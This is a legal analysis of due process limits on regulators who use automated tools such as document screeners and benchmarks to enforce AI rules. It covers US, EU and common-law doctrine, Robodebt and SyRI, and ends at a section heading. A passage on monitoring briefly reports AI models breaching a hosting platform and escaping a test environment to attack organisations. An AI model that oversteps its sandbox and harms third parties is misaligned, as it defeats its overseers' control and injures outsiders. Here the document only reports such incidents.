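# Due process limits when agencies use automated tools to enforce rules against AI developers

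## How regulators use automated tools on AI developers, and what due process means

AI developers, the companies that build AI models and systems, now answer to regulators under AI-specific laws in the European Union and some US states. They also answer to older consumer-protection agencies. These regulators have much to read and test and few staff, so they have good reason to use software. Here, an automated tool is any software whose output an agency uses in enforcement, from a fixed rule that picks out files with a missing chapter to a large language model. A flag is an output indicating that a developer may have broken a rule, and a finding is the agency's own formal conclusion that the developer broke it.

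Many legal rules govern how an agency moves from a flag to a finding to a fine. In the United States, this law is called due process, the constitutional rule that government must use fair procedures before taking someone's liberty or property. The EU counterpart is the rights of defence, which let a party know the case against it, see the evidence and respond before an adverse decision. Courts developed both with human officials in mind. The software disputes they have since heard mostly come from other fields. These disputes involved Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised welfare debts automatically; the Dutch SyRI system, which singled out people for fraud checks; and, in the Wisconsin case *Loomis*, a risk score used in sentencing. How much of this law applies to AI developers depends partly on what the agency's tools do.

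### Four uses of a tool, and the public record on each

The most obvious use is reading filed documents. A language model can compare each developer's file with a checklist of what the law requires and list the gaps. If an official needs two days per file, 400 files take one person 800 working days, or more than three years, while a language model gets through them in an afternoon. Files have begun to arrive. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal questions on 24 August 2026. The AI Office is the European Commission body that enforces the EU's AI Act against providers (the Act's word for developers) of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, and against some AI systems.

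Who reads the replies, and whether automated tools are involved, is not public. The best clue is a job advert for about 40 contract staff for 2027, the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). It assigns preliminary document review to paralegals, while operations specialists sort incoming communications and point out inconsistencies and missed deadlines. The advert does not show whether these staff would use automated tools to read what they receive.

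*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) proposes a blueprint for an automated "Inspector" that would take in everything legally relevant about an AI system and produce a diagnosis precise enough to name the faulty dataset and the provision it breaches. Marino and Lane concede in a note that a regulator running the Inspector might not see enough of the system to get such a precise diagnosis, which matters to a developer who has to respond to one. They also use "false positive" to mean that the tool passes a system that breaks the rules, whereas in enforcement the term usually means that a tool wrongly flags a compliant developer.

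Among regulators' uses of automated tools on AI developers, model testing has the most public evidence. Testers send the model large numbers of prompts, or set it tasks in a simulated environment, and software scores the results. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that the Commission can demand access to the model's programming interface, source code and weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) for this testing. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging of the testers' activity.

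The European Commission lists developing evaluation tools and benchmarks among the AI Office's tasks, and it is also buying them. The EU AI Act Newsletter described a €9.08 million tender in six lots. Five cover particular risks, such as cyber offence or loss of control, and the sixth covers software to evaluate AI agents. The Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, calls for new evaluation tools that are "private to the Commission". FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, leads the consortium for the lot on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. In its announcement, *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, it promises the AI Office benchmarks and assessments of frontier models.

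The AI Office is preparing to test models with software. It is not publicly known whether it has run such a test on a named company's model as part of a case. Secret tests with logging turned off make scientific sense, because a developer cannot train its model to pass a test it has never seen. But they will make it harder for a developer to dispute the score later.

Monitoring means watching what happens after a model exists, through incident reports, complaints, press stories and samples of a system's public output. So far, the AI Office has mostly announced tools that rely on people choosing to submit information. Mätzler mentions a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for downstream providers, the companies that build on someone else's model. The tender also covers ongoing risk monitoring, but it is unclear how far the contractors will automate it.

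In the best-known matter to date, the regulator did not need an automated detector because the companies disclosed the incidents themselves. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its models had breached Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The European Commission then sent both companies requests for information (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

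Agencies can rank targets by using software to score each developer, so that their few investigators start with the highest scores. Tax authorities have long chosen audits this way. No public evidence shows that the AI Office or any US enforcer uses software to rank AI developers. Ranking the largest developers would add little because officials already know who they are. A ranking would be more useful for choosing among hundreds of smaller providers, but they are also the least able to contest a mistaken score.

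There is less evidence from the United States on all four uses. The National Law Review's *No Single AI Rulebook but Plenty of Investigators* (2026) warns AI companies that regulators will compare their public claims with what their engineers and internal tests showed. A language model could do much of that comparison, but the warning is about investigators in general and doesn't describe any automated tool.

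Pressure to automate is likely to grow. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), criticises the AI Act for basing its most demanding duties on providers' own declarations. It urges the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about, for example, computing power and evaluation results.

### Who can punish an AI developer

The table gives the position on 6 December 2026.

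| Route | Who investigates | Who decides | Maximum penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 101 (general-purpose models) | AI Office | European Commission | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fining powers since 2 August 2026; information requests sent |
| AI Act, Article 75c (certain AI systems) | AI Office | AI Office | 7% or €35 million for prohibited practices; 3% or €15 million for most other breaches; 1% or €7.5 million for misleading information; daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover | Law in force since July 2026; detailed procedural rules published in draft |
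| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act, Section 5 | FTC staff | The FTC after an administrative hearing, or a federal court; a court for civil penalties | Generally no fine for a first breach of the ban on unfair or deceptive conduct; $53,088 for each violation of an FTC order or rule (2025 figure) | In force |
| California, SB 53 | State attorney general | State court | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
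| New York, RAISE Act | State attorney general | State court | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Signed December 2025; takes effect 1 January 2027 |

Article 101 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models. Article 75c, which the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added, covers AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with some exceptions, and AI systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. A chatbot and its underlying model can therefore fall under different articles, although one office examines both. The European Commission's *Article 101* text requires the Commission to show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently. Article 75c has no such condition, although the AI Act elsewhere makes intent a factor in the size of the fine.

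Article 101 caps fines at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, "whichever is higher", so €15 million is the maximum for any model developer with turnover below €500 million. The Commission could therefore fine a developer with sales of €5 million up to three times its annual sales, though any fine must still be proportionate. Article 75c takes its amounts from Article 99, which applies the lower of the two figures to smaller companies, but Article 101 has no such reduction.

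The EU cases are at an early stage. Stanciuc, relaying a Bloomberg report, writes that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) describes draft rules for Article 75c under which each of six investigative steps would restart the five-year time limit for imposing fines, with a cap of ten years. The consultation closed on 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

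The two state laws apply only to the largest developers of the most heavily trained models, and cover matters such as publishing a safety framework and reporting incidents. Their future is less certain than that of the EU rules. The National Law Review notes that the US Justice Department has a task force for challenging state AI laws and has already moved to intervene in a case over Colorado's law.

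The procedural protections a developer gets depend on who decides the penalty. An attorney general seeking a penalty under SB 53 has to persuade a judge in a full civil lawsuit before the developer owes anything. In the EU, the Commission itself investigates, accuses and fines the developer, so any fair process before the fine has to come from the Commission. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine afterwards.

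A tool that reads documents would most naturally start with those required by Article 53 of the AI Act. Each provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, keep it up to date and give it to the AI Office on request. Providers of some open-source models are exempt.

A fictional regulator collects technical documentation from 400 AI providers and checks it with a language-model tool. The tool flags the documentation of one fictional developer, Brackwater, as failing the duty in Article 53. No official has read the file yet. The regulator now has to work out what it may lawfully do with the flag.

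### The American test: *Mathews v. Eldridge*

George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits until officials, after reading a questionnaire from him and reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, decided that he was no longer disabled. They let him answer in writing but gave him no hearing before the payments stopped. Eldridge argued that the Constitution entitled him to one. In 1976, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the US Supreme Court disagreed, and in doing so it set out the test that American courts still apply when someone claims that a procedure was too thin. A court weighs:

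- the private interest at stake, meaning what the person stands to lose and how badly;
- the risk that the existing procedure will get the answer wrong, and how much an extra safeguard would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including what the extra safeguard would cost in money and staff time.

Eldridge lost on all three factors. Disability benefits, unlike welfare, did not depend on being poor, and a claimant who later won received back pay. The decision to stop benefits depended on medical reports, so a hearing beforehand would have added little. Holding one for everyone in that position would also have been expensive.

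Suppose a US agency wants to fine Brackwater. The private interest is money. The fine may be large, but a court can order a refund, and most companies can survive the wait, unlike a person living on benefits. This makes the interest weaker than the size of the fine suggests. It is stronger for a small firm facing a fine several times its income. A refund also does not bring back customers lost when the agency publishes its finding.

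Using the tool affects the risk of error. A language model may miss an annex, misread a table or apply the wrong version of the duty. The agency can guard against such errors by telling Brackwater which requirement its file supposedly fails and letting it reply. This extra safeguard costs very little and is very effective. If the missing evaluation results are on page 212, Brackwater will find them within the hour. The *Mathews* Court also considered error across the general run of cases, not the rare exceptions, so the tool's performance on all 400 files matters more than one striking mistake.

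The government's burden is small. The Social Security system handled an enormous number of disability claims, while this agency has 400 files and presumably far fewer flags. It can hardly argue that it lacks the time to write to the developers it plans to fine.

The balance therefore favors giving a developer notice, the substance of the evidence and a real chance to answer before a fine, but probably not an oral hearing on every disputed paragraph. It supports few protections before that stage, because due process protects against the loss of liberty or property, and an official who opens a file because a tool flagged a developer has taken neither. In *Hannah v. Larche* (1960), the Supreme Court held that a purely investigative body need not give the people it investigates the rights of a trial.

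Jerry Mashaw, a law professor, objected in 1976 that under the test, procedure matters almost entirely for accuracy and a person's dignity counts for little. That objection is serious for someone claiming benefits but weaker for a company, which has less claim to dignity. A more practical problem is that an official building a case cannot be sure how a judge will strike the balance.

American law also goes beyond *Mathews*. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the US securities regulator had to seek civil penalties for securities fraud in federal court, with a jury. Where that reasoning applies, the developer's main protection is the trial.

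### The EU's list of rights and the common law

Three articles of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights matter most to a developer facing a fine. Article 41, the right to good administration, gives a person the right to be heard before an EU body takes an individual measure against them, to see their own file, and to receive reasons for the decision. Article 47 guarantees an effective remedy before an independent court. Article 48 guarantees the presumption of innocence and the rights of defence to anyone charged with an offence, and the EU courts have applied the presumption to companies accused of breaking competition law.

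Article 41 binds EU institutions, not national authorities, but the EU courts treat the right to a hearing as a general principle of EU law, so a national regulator applying the AI Act must respect it too. The AI Act's own rules reflect this right. Before the Commission fines a model provider, it must send the provider its preliminary findings, which set out its case in writing, and hear the provider's answer.

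Under the Charter, unlike under *Mathews*, nobody has to show that a hearing for Brackwater would be worth its cost. The company already has a right to be heard, and the argument is about the limits of that right. The Charter allows limits that are proportionate and leave the core of the right intact, which is why the Commission can refuse to show one company another's business secrets. European judges therefore weigh competing interests, as American judges do, but only after recognizing the right.

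In Britain, Australia, Canada and other common-law countries, judges developed procedural fairness case by case. Its two old rules are that an official must hear the other side before deciding against it and must not be biased. How full the hearing must be depends on the context. The usual starting point in Britain is *Doody* (1993), a case about life prisoners, in which the House of Lords held that fairness will very often require telling a person the gist of the case they have to answer, which may be much less than the full file. If a developer is accused on the basis of a tool's output, it could matter a great deal whether the gist includes the fact that a tool was used.

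### Who these rules protect

Companies can claim nearly all of these due process protections. The US Supreme Court has treated corporations as "persons" under the due process clauses since the nineteenth century. The EU's Court of Justice held in *DEB* (2010) that companies can rely on Article 47 of the Charter, and it has long recognised their rights of defence in competition cases. Foreign developers have weaker protection in the United States. A federal appeals court held in 1999, in a case about an Iranian opposition group, that a foreign entity with neither property nor presence in the country has no due process rights there. American due process may therefore not cover a laboratory abroad that only posts its model online.

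Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that seriously affect them. It protects only "data subjects", meaning living human beings, though people often cite it as a general ban on government by algorithm. Brackwater is a company, so the article does not protect it. The GDPR also does not govern the Commission, which has its own data protection regulation with a matching article limited to natural persons. An individual who publishes a model under their own name could perhaps invoke these provisions, but a company has to rely on the Charter.

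The more important question for a judge is how a developer differs from the people in the precedents. Most of the case law on automated decisions concerns benefit claimants and defendants who had little money, no expert, and no idea that software had played a part. A large AI developer can hire lawyers and statisticians, and its engineers may understand the agency's language model better than the agency does, or may even have built it. Government lawyers will point out these differences, and courts are unlikely to feel the same urgency about protecting the developer.

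The developer also holds most of the evidence. A welfare agency typically knows more about its own records than the claimant does, whereas the AI Office knows about a model mainly from what the provider tells it or lets it test. The developer can therefore correct a mistaken flag quickly, which makes it more useful to ask. But if the developer was slow to hand over evidence, the regulator can fairly point to that delay when the developer complains that the evidence is thin.

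Trade secrets also make it harder to disclose the evidence. A welfare claimant who asks to see the evidence usually wants their own records. A developer's file may contain training methods that rivals would pay for, and when the tool has compared 400 files, the evidence against Brackwater may include other companies' secrets. Disclosing it could harm those companies, whereas disclosure in a welfare case does little harm to other claimants.

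These differences matter less for small developers. A five-person company with one open model may have only the technical skill on that list, yet it faces the same €15 million ceiling. A judge who assumes that AI companies are rich will therefore get its case wrong.

### Advice written for enforcement tools: ACUS Recommendation 2024-5

*Mathews*, the Charter and the common law all predate language models, but US federal agencies also have guidance written for automated enforcement tools. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a small federal body, studies how agencies work and recommends improvements, which agencies are free to ignore. Its *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* (Recommendation 2024-5) covers tools that monitor compliance, detect possible breaches, choose targets for investigation and gather evidence. It excludes basic scientific and computing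 tools, so a tool that applies a very simple fixed rule might fall outside it.

ACUS sees benefits in using automated tools to synthesise voluminous records and find patterns in complex filings. It also warns that the tools can be opaque and repeat bias at scale, and that staff may hand over too much of the decision to them. Its eight recommendations begin before an agency uses a tool. The agency should consider whether the tool will improve accuracy and consistency, whether officials can understand and explain its output, whether it will shift authority from officials to the tool, and whether it could expose trade secrets. The agency should then assess the risks, including how the tool's developers trained and tested it and how far it depends on complete and truthful data, and set up oversight to match. Staff who rely on the output need training in its limits.

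The remaining recommendations deal with people outside the agency. When an agency notifies a company of a step in an investigation, inspection, audit or prosecution, it should specify whether an algorithmic tool "provided a meaningful basis" for that step. It should list on its website the tools it meaningfully uses to find breaches and describe the sources and nature of their data. It should consult those the tools affect and give them an effective way to complain. The last recommendation asks the federal Chief AI Officer Council to help agencies learn from one another.

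The recommendation on notices matters most to developers, because a company cannot challenge a tool it does not know about. But ACUS does not define a "meaningful basis", so an agency could decide that a flag only prompted an official to look and that the official's own reading was the basis for everything after. The advice on both notices and websites applies only to the extent that it is consistent with existing legal requirements. If an agency does not follow the advice, the recommendation itself gives the company no remedy.

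ACUS based its recommendation partly on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and on a 2024 White House budget office memorandum, which the office replaced in April 2025. The recommendation was always advisory, so these changes did not affect its force. It covers the FTC but is not addressed to the attorneys general of California and New York, or to the AI Office. A federal agency that followed it would tell Brackwater, in its first letter, that a language model had picked out the file. The agency could still withhold the prompt, the model's name and its error rate.

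## Checking that the law lets the agency act on a machine's output

A regulator could follow all of the ACUS advice and still lack the legal power to act on its flag against Brackwater. Agencies have only the powers that legislation gives them, and buying software does not expand them. So an official's first job is to check whether the statute lets the agency draw this inference from this data and impose this consequence because of it.

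In Brackwater's case, the inference is that the company never wrote down any evaluation results, because the language model found none in the file. The data is a set of documents Brackwater sent at the regulator's request. The consequence could be a letter, a formal investigation or a fine, and evidence that justifies a letter may be far too weak to justify a fine. An agency can get any of these points wrong even when its software works exactly as intended, as Australia's government did for more than four years.

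### Robodebt

From July 2015 to November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran an automated system to recover welfare overpayments, which the public came to call Robodebt. Many benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, so recipients reported their earnings every fortnight. The tax office recorded what employers had paid a person over a longer period, often a full year. The system divided that total evenly among the fortnights, a step that lawyers in the later cases called income averaging, and treated a gap between the result and the person's own reports as a possible overpayment.

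Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, claims benefits only in the year's other 13, and truthfully reports no income while on benefits. Averaging spreads the A$13,000 over all 26 fortnights, which gives an income of A$500 in each. In this simplified example, the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100, so an income of A$500 would cut it by A$200. The system therefore calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights on benefits, or A$2,600 in total, although the student owes nothing.

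Averaging can also make it seem that the government underpaid. At the same rates, a student with the same job who claimed all year would be entitled to A$7,150, but averaging gives A$7,800. The correct amount depends on when the person worked, which the tax figure doesn't show.

Legally, a person owed a debt only if they had received a benefit they weren't entitled to, and entitlement to these payments depended on their income in each fortnight. The division was correct, and the tax data may have been too, but dividing an annual total gives a person's actual fortnightly income only if their wage is steady. Peter Whiteford, an expert who reported to the later Royal Commission, wrote in The Conversation that averaging was unlikely to be accurate for people without standard full-time hours. Averaging was a particular problem for students because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

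The department required recipients to supply the evidence it lacked. As Justice Beach explained in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), a recipient who did not provide enough information to explain the discrepancy was given a debt. The department then took the money from later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. This reversed the burden of proof, because a government that claims a debt normally has to prove it. The department had legal powers to get pay records from employers, but instead it treated a failure to respond as proof of the debt, for periods that went back as far as the 2010–11 financial year.

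The benefits agency Centrelink averaged Deanna Amato's income for the 2012 financial year across 26 fortnights and decided that she owed a debt. She challenged it in the Federal Court with help from Victoria Legal Aid. The government conceded shortly before the hearing, and Justice Davies made orders by consent on 27 November 2019. The Canberra Times reported that the government also accepted that it had acted unlawfully by adding a 10 per cent penalty and seizing her tax refund. According to Information Age, the orders described the conclusion that a debt had arisen as "irrational, in the requisite legal sense", because no probative material supported it. Because both sides agreed to the orders, they carry less weight as precedent than a full judgment on a contested argument would.

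A class action led by Katherine Prygodicz had begun eight days earlier. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Justice Murphy recorded that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The law firm Maurice Blackburn noted that the government promised to refund that money separately from the settlement. The settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain group members.

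Justice Murphy's formal declaration is narrower than people tend to remember. It covers debts where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the government assumed, solely by averaging tax data, that the person had earned more than they reported. An average backed up by payslips or a fixed salary would fall outside it. The lesson for an AI regulator is that an inference needs evidence that its underlying assumption holds for the particular company.

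In 2021 Justice Murphy saw little evidence that ministers and senior officials had actually known that the scheme was unlawful. The claimants later used new material uncovered by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, the civil wrong of deliberately or recklessly abusing official power. On 23 June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the operative parts of the old settlement, though not the declaration, and approved a new one with A$475 million in compensation. The new settlement also covers people who suffered a psychiatric illness because of a group member's death. The judge noted that the government had kept the scheme going despite legal advice that it was unlawful and numerous tribunal decisions rejecting income averaging. Santow and Sacher (2026), of the University of Technology Sydney, put the cost to taxpayers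 of addressing the injustice at about A$2 billion.

The Commission made 57 recommendations, several of them about legal authority. It said proposals for new government programmes should state whether they need a change in the law, attach any legal advice on that point and say whether the government's own solicitor agrees. It also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, with a clear way to seek review, published algorithms and a body to audit them.

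That framework has been slow to arrive. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and the department was still consulting in September 2026. On 7 September, Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a private member's bill. According to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026), it would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory. The government seemed unlikely to support it. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that a government bill on disability support would let computers make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. It also reported that the information commissioner's office had studied 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed on their websites that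 they did so.

The Robodebt case applies only partly to AI developers. Justice Murphy began from the principle that the state needs a proper legal basis before it asserts that someone owes it money, which holds whether or not the debtor is poor. But he also stressed that many recipients were vulnerable and could not easily challenge a debt, which a large developer cannot claim. A developer would also struggle to win compensation on the Australian scale for an investigation that ended without a fine.

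### SyRI and the right to private life

The Dutch SyRI system (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or risk indication system) picked out people and companies for fraud investigations rather than claiming debts. The Hague District Court (2020) described how it worked. Public bodies such as municipalities, benefit agencies and the tax administration asked the social affairs minister to link their records. The law allowed 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property, housing, education, debts and health insurance. A processing agency replaced names with codes and ran the records through a risk model, which gave points for each indicator and produced a hit when the total passed a set threshold. The agency then restored the names on the hits and passed them to a government analysis unit, which decided which ones should become risk reports. A report could stay on a register for two years, and no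 law required anyone to tell the person about it.

On 5 February 2020 the court held that the SyRI legislation breached Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. The judges accepted that fighting welfare fraud was a pressing need and that the state should use new technology to do it, but they found the legislation "insufficiently transparent and verifiable". The state had kept the model and its indicators secret, arguing that people would otherwise adjust their behaviour. The judges therefore could not check the state's claim that SyRI used a simple decision tree, or rule out bias against poorer people and immigrants. They also found it hard to see how anyone could defend themselves against a risk report.

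The human check of the hits did not make the scheme lawful, because the method for the final selection was also secret. The law also did not provide for an independent body to assess, before a project began, whether it needed so much data.

Under Article 8, an interference with private life needs a legal basis that people can find and understand, and it must be necessary in a democratic society. The SyRI court decided the case on necessity, finding that the law contained too few safeguards to justify the intrusion. It expressly left open whether the law met the first requirement, although people often cite SyRI for the similar idea that its legal basis was too opaque.

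The court held that a risk report significantly affected a person even if no investigation followed, but it did not decide whether the report was an automated decision of the kind that the GDPR restricts. It also did not rule on the claims about a fair trial and an effective remedy. It refused to order the state to release the risk models, because the claimants could seek them through the administrative courts, and it held that risk profiling is not unlawful in itself. The campaign group Privacy First, one of the claimants, reports that the state did not appeal, so the judgment is final. It is still a first-instance decision from one country.

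The SyRI judges reasoned throughout from the private lives of individuals, although the system's risk reports could name companies and the state told the court that it was developing a risk model for certain companies. Companies do have some protection under Article 8. In *Société Colas Est v. France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights held that inspectors violated Article 8 when they searched companies' premises without a judge's prior authorisation. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v. Norway* (2013), it held that a tax office's demand for a copy of a server shared by three companies interfered with their Article 8 rights but was justified, and it gave the state more latitude because the targets were companies. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Volker und Markus Schecke* (2010) that a company can rely on the Charter's data protection rights only so far as its official name identifies an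 individual.

Brackwater would therefore probably lose an Article 8 claim if the tool read only the technical documentation that the law requires Brackwater to keep for the regulator. Its claim would be stronger if the tool searched staff emails or the whole contents of a server.

The court's point about defending oneself is more useful to Brackwater because it doesn't depend on private life. A developer can make the same argument under Articles 41 and 47 of the Charter, citing SyRI only as persuasive support. The state's secrecy also damaged its own case, so an agency that keeps its model from the accused company should still be ready to show a judge how the model works.

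### What the AI Act lets the AI Office do with a tool

The AI Act gives the AI Office broad powers to gather material, with separate articles for general-purpose models and for the AI systems the Office supervises.

| Provision | What the AI Office or Commission may do | What this gives a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 (models) | Request the provider's documentation and any other information necessary to assess compliance | Files to read |
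| Article 92 (models) | Evaluate a model if the Article 91 information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks | Access for automated tests, usually after the documents have proved inadequate |
| Article 75a(2) (systems) | Open an investigation on reasonable grounds to suspect a breach | A possible use for a flag, if the flag is good enough |
| Article 75a(3), (4) and (6) (systems) | Request information, inspect premises, and order access to systems and explanations of them | Files, records and system access, even before a formal investigation |

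None of these provisions mentions software that reads or scores the material. This probably doesn't matter for reading, since an official who may read a file may also search it by keyword, and using a language model to find a missing chapter is not very different. Linking many sources is harder to justify without a specific legal basis, as the SyRI case showed, especially if the files contain personal data about a developer's staff.

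The European Parliament and Council also limited the AI Office to using information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to a recital, the Office may not avoid the limits on a specific power by relying on a related general one. Officials would need another legal basis to train a screening tool on this information and lend it to competition investigators.

A tool's flag could supply "reasonable grounds to suspect", which Article 75a does not define. How much suspicion a flag justifies depends on how often the tool is right, and a flag from a tool that marks half of all files means very little. A company may get an early chance to test the flag if officials want to search its offices and national law requires a judge's authorisation. The judge may ask the AI Office to explain its grounds for suspicion in detail, so an official whose only ground is a flag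 should expect to have to explain it. The judge cannot demand the case file or review whether the inspection is necessary.

These powers let the AI Office gather evidence but don't settle what that evidence proves. The AI Office could repeat Robodebt's reversed burden of proof by writing to Brackwater, "our system found no evaluation results; explain this within two weeks or we will find a breach". It doesn't need to, because Article 101 lets the Commission fine a model provider for failing to answer an Article 91 request without treating silence as proof of the underlying breach. For AI systems, the AI Office must choose between a simple request, which has to tell the company that it need not answer, and a formal decision with penalties attached. Treating an unanswered simple request as proof of a breach would be very hard to defend.

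The AI Act moves part of the burden to the developer. Under Articles 53 and 55, a provider that follows neither an approved code of practice nor a harmonised standard has to demonstrate another adequate way of complying. The EU's legislature enacted that rule openly, whereas Australia's parliament never enacted one that let the department presume steady earnings. Even under the EU rule, a provider has to explain how it complies but does not have to disprove every flag.

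European courts also accept some presumptions that no statute contains. In *Akzo Nobel* (2009), the Court of Justice confirmed that the Commission may presume that a parent company decisively influences the conduct of a subsidiary it wholly owns, unless the parent shows otherwise. Full ownership almost always brings control. An agency that wants a similar presumption for its automated flags cannot claim they are as reliable unless it can say how often they are right.

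### Can a failed benchmark prove a breach?

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks or questions with a scoring rule. Whether a bad score shows a breach depends on the wording of the duty, so an official has to compare the score with that wording.

Suppose a benchmark sends a model 1,000 requests for help with dangerous pathogens. The model refuses 880, and the benchmark's makers regard 950 as a pass. If the model has systemic risk, Article 55 obliges the provider to evaluate it, assess and mitigate those risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack. It does not require 950 refusals. The score is relevant because the model would probably have scored higher if the provider had mitigated the risk well. But to find a breach, the Commission would need to show what the provider knew, what it did, and why that fell short. To impose a fine, it would also have to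 show intent or negligence.

Automated testing fits more closely with the AI Act's new prohibition on systems that generate sexual images of real people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The prohibition covers systems not designed for that purpose if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. Automated testing can establish reproducibility better than a witness could. If 300 of 1,000 ordinary prompts produce such images, few judges would want further proof that the outcome is reproducible. The tests also provide some evidence about the safeguards, but the AI Office would still have to examine what the provider had installed and what was technically possible.

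For documentation duties, an automated tool can check for almost exactly what the law requires, such as whether a file contains the required description of the training process. A missing description doesn't prove a violation, though, because Article 53 requires a provider to draw up the documentation, and the provider may have done so but forgotten to attach it.

Elsewhere in the AI Act, Article 51 lets the Commission use indicators and benchmarks to decide whether a model has the high-impact capabilities that bring it under the systemic-risk rules. It also presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. A developer can argue that the EU's legislature said so when it wanted a number to have legal consequences, and that it did not do this for breaches. The Commission's best reply is that EU courts let an authority rely on any reliable evidence,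 so it needs no special permission to use a score. Both points are sound, so the Commission may use the score as evidence of a breach but may not treat it as the definition of one.

American law leads to a similar result. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Supreme Court told federal judges to interpret statutes themselves instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading. The FTC therefore cannot expect deference if it claims that a low score amounts to deception. It would have to show that the company made a misleading claim that mattered to consumers, such as advertising a refusal rate that its model never achieved. Under California's SB 53, a large developer can owe penalties for failing to follow its own published safety framework. If that framework promises to withhold any model that fails a named test, the developer has set the legal threshold itself, and a failing score may be most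 of the evidence the attorney general needs.

An official can guard against most of these mistakes by writing a short legal note before the tool runs, an idea borrowed from the Royal Commission. The note should name the duty, the power the agency used to obtain each set of data, and the most serious step the agency can take based on a flag without further evidence.

### White House guidance on agencies' use of AI

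The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) also instructs US federal agencies on their own use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas 2024), a study for ACUS, reports that the Securities and Exchange Commission uses machine learning to identify suspicious filings and that the Environmental Protection Agency was experimenting with automated selection of inspection sites. The study counts OMB's guidance among the most significant federal moves to govern such uses. That guidance was then memorandum M-24-10, on which ACUS also relied. Its replacement, M-25-21, keeps much of the structure but puts more emphasis on rapid adoption.

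OMB memo M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect on matters such as civil rights, access to services, or safety. Agencies must test such tools before deployment, assess their impact, monitor them, train staff, keep human oversight, and offer people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using noncompliant tools, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

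The memorandum may not help a company facing a fine much. If an official reads the file after the tool raises a flag, the agency will say that the official's reading was the principal basis for its decision. The interests the memorandum protects also suit individuals better than a developer that objects to a fine. Karanicolas makes a related criticism of risk-based rules in general, that they manage structural harm better than they prevent harm to particular individuals. The memorandum also does not bind the attorneys general of California and New York.

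A company almost certainly could not enforce the memorandum directly in court. It is an instruction within the executive branch, and the presidential order behind it includes the usual clause saying that the order creates no enforceable rights. In the AI in Government Act of 2020, Congress directed OMB to issue AI guidance but did not give companies a right to sue over it. The same would be true of a successor memorandum unless Congress changed the law.

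A developer's lawyers might instead cite *Accardi* (1954), in which the Supreme Court held that the government had to follow its own deportation regulations. Later cases limit that argument when the rule is only internal guidance. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the Court held that the Social Security claims manual had no legal force. In *United States v. Caceres* (1979), tax agents recorded conversations without the approval that their agency's manual required, and the Court still allowed prosecutors to use the recordings. A judge could likewise admit evidence from an untested tool despite the breach of OMB's instructions.

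The developer has a stronger case if the agency has put the practices into a regulation, because a regulation binds the agency. Otherwise, the memorandum is useful mainly for the records it requires. Agencies have to keep inventories of their AI uses and prepare impact assessments for the high-impact ones. If an agency had warned in its own assessment that the tool often missed annexes, and then fined Brackwater over a missing annex without checking, the company could argue that the decision was arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute under which courts review federal agencies. Brackwater would not need to enforce the memorandum to make this claim, because the claim rests on the agency ignoring what it knew.

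## Measuring how often the tool is wrong

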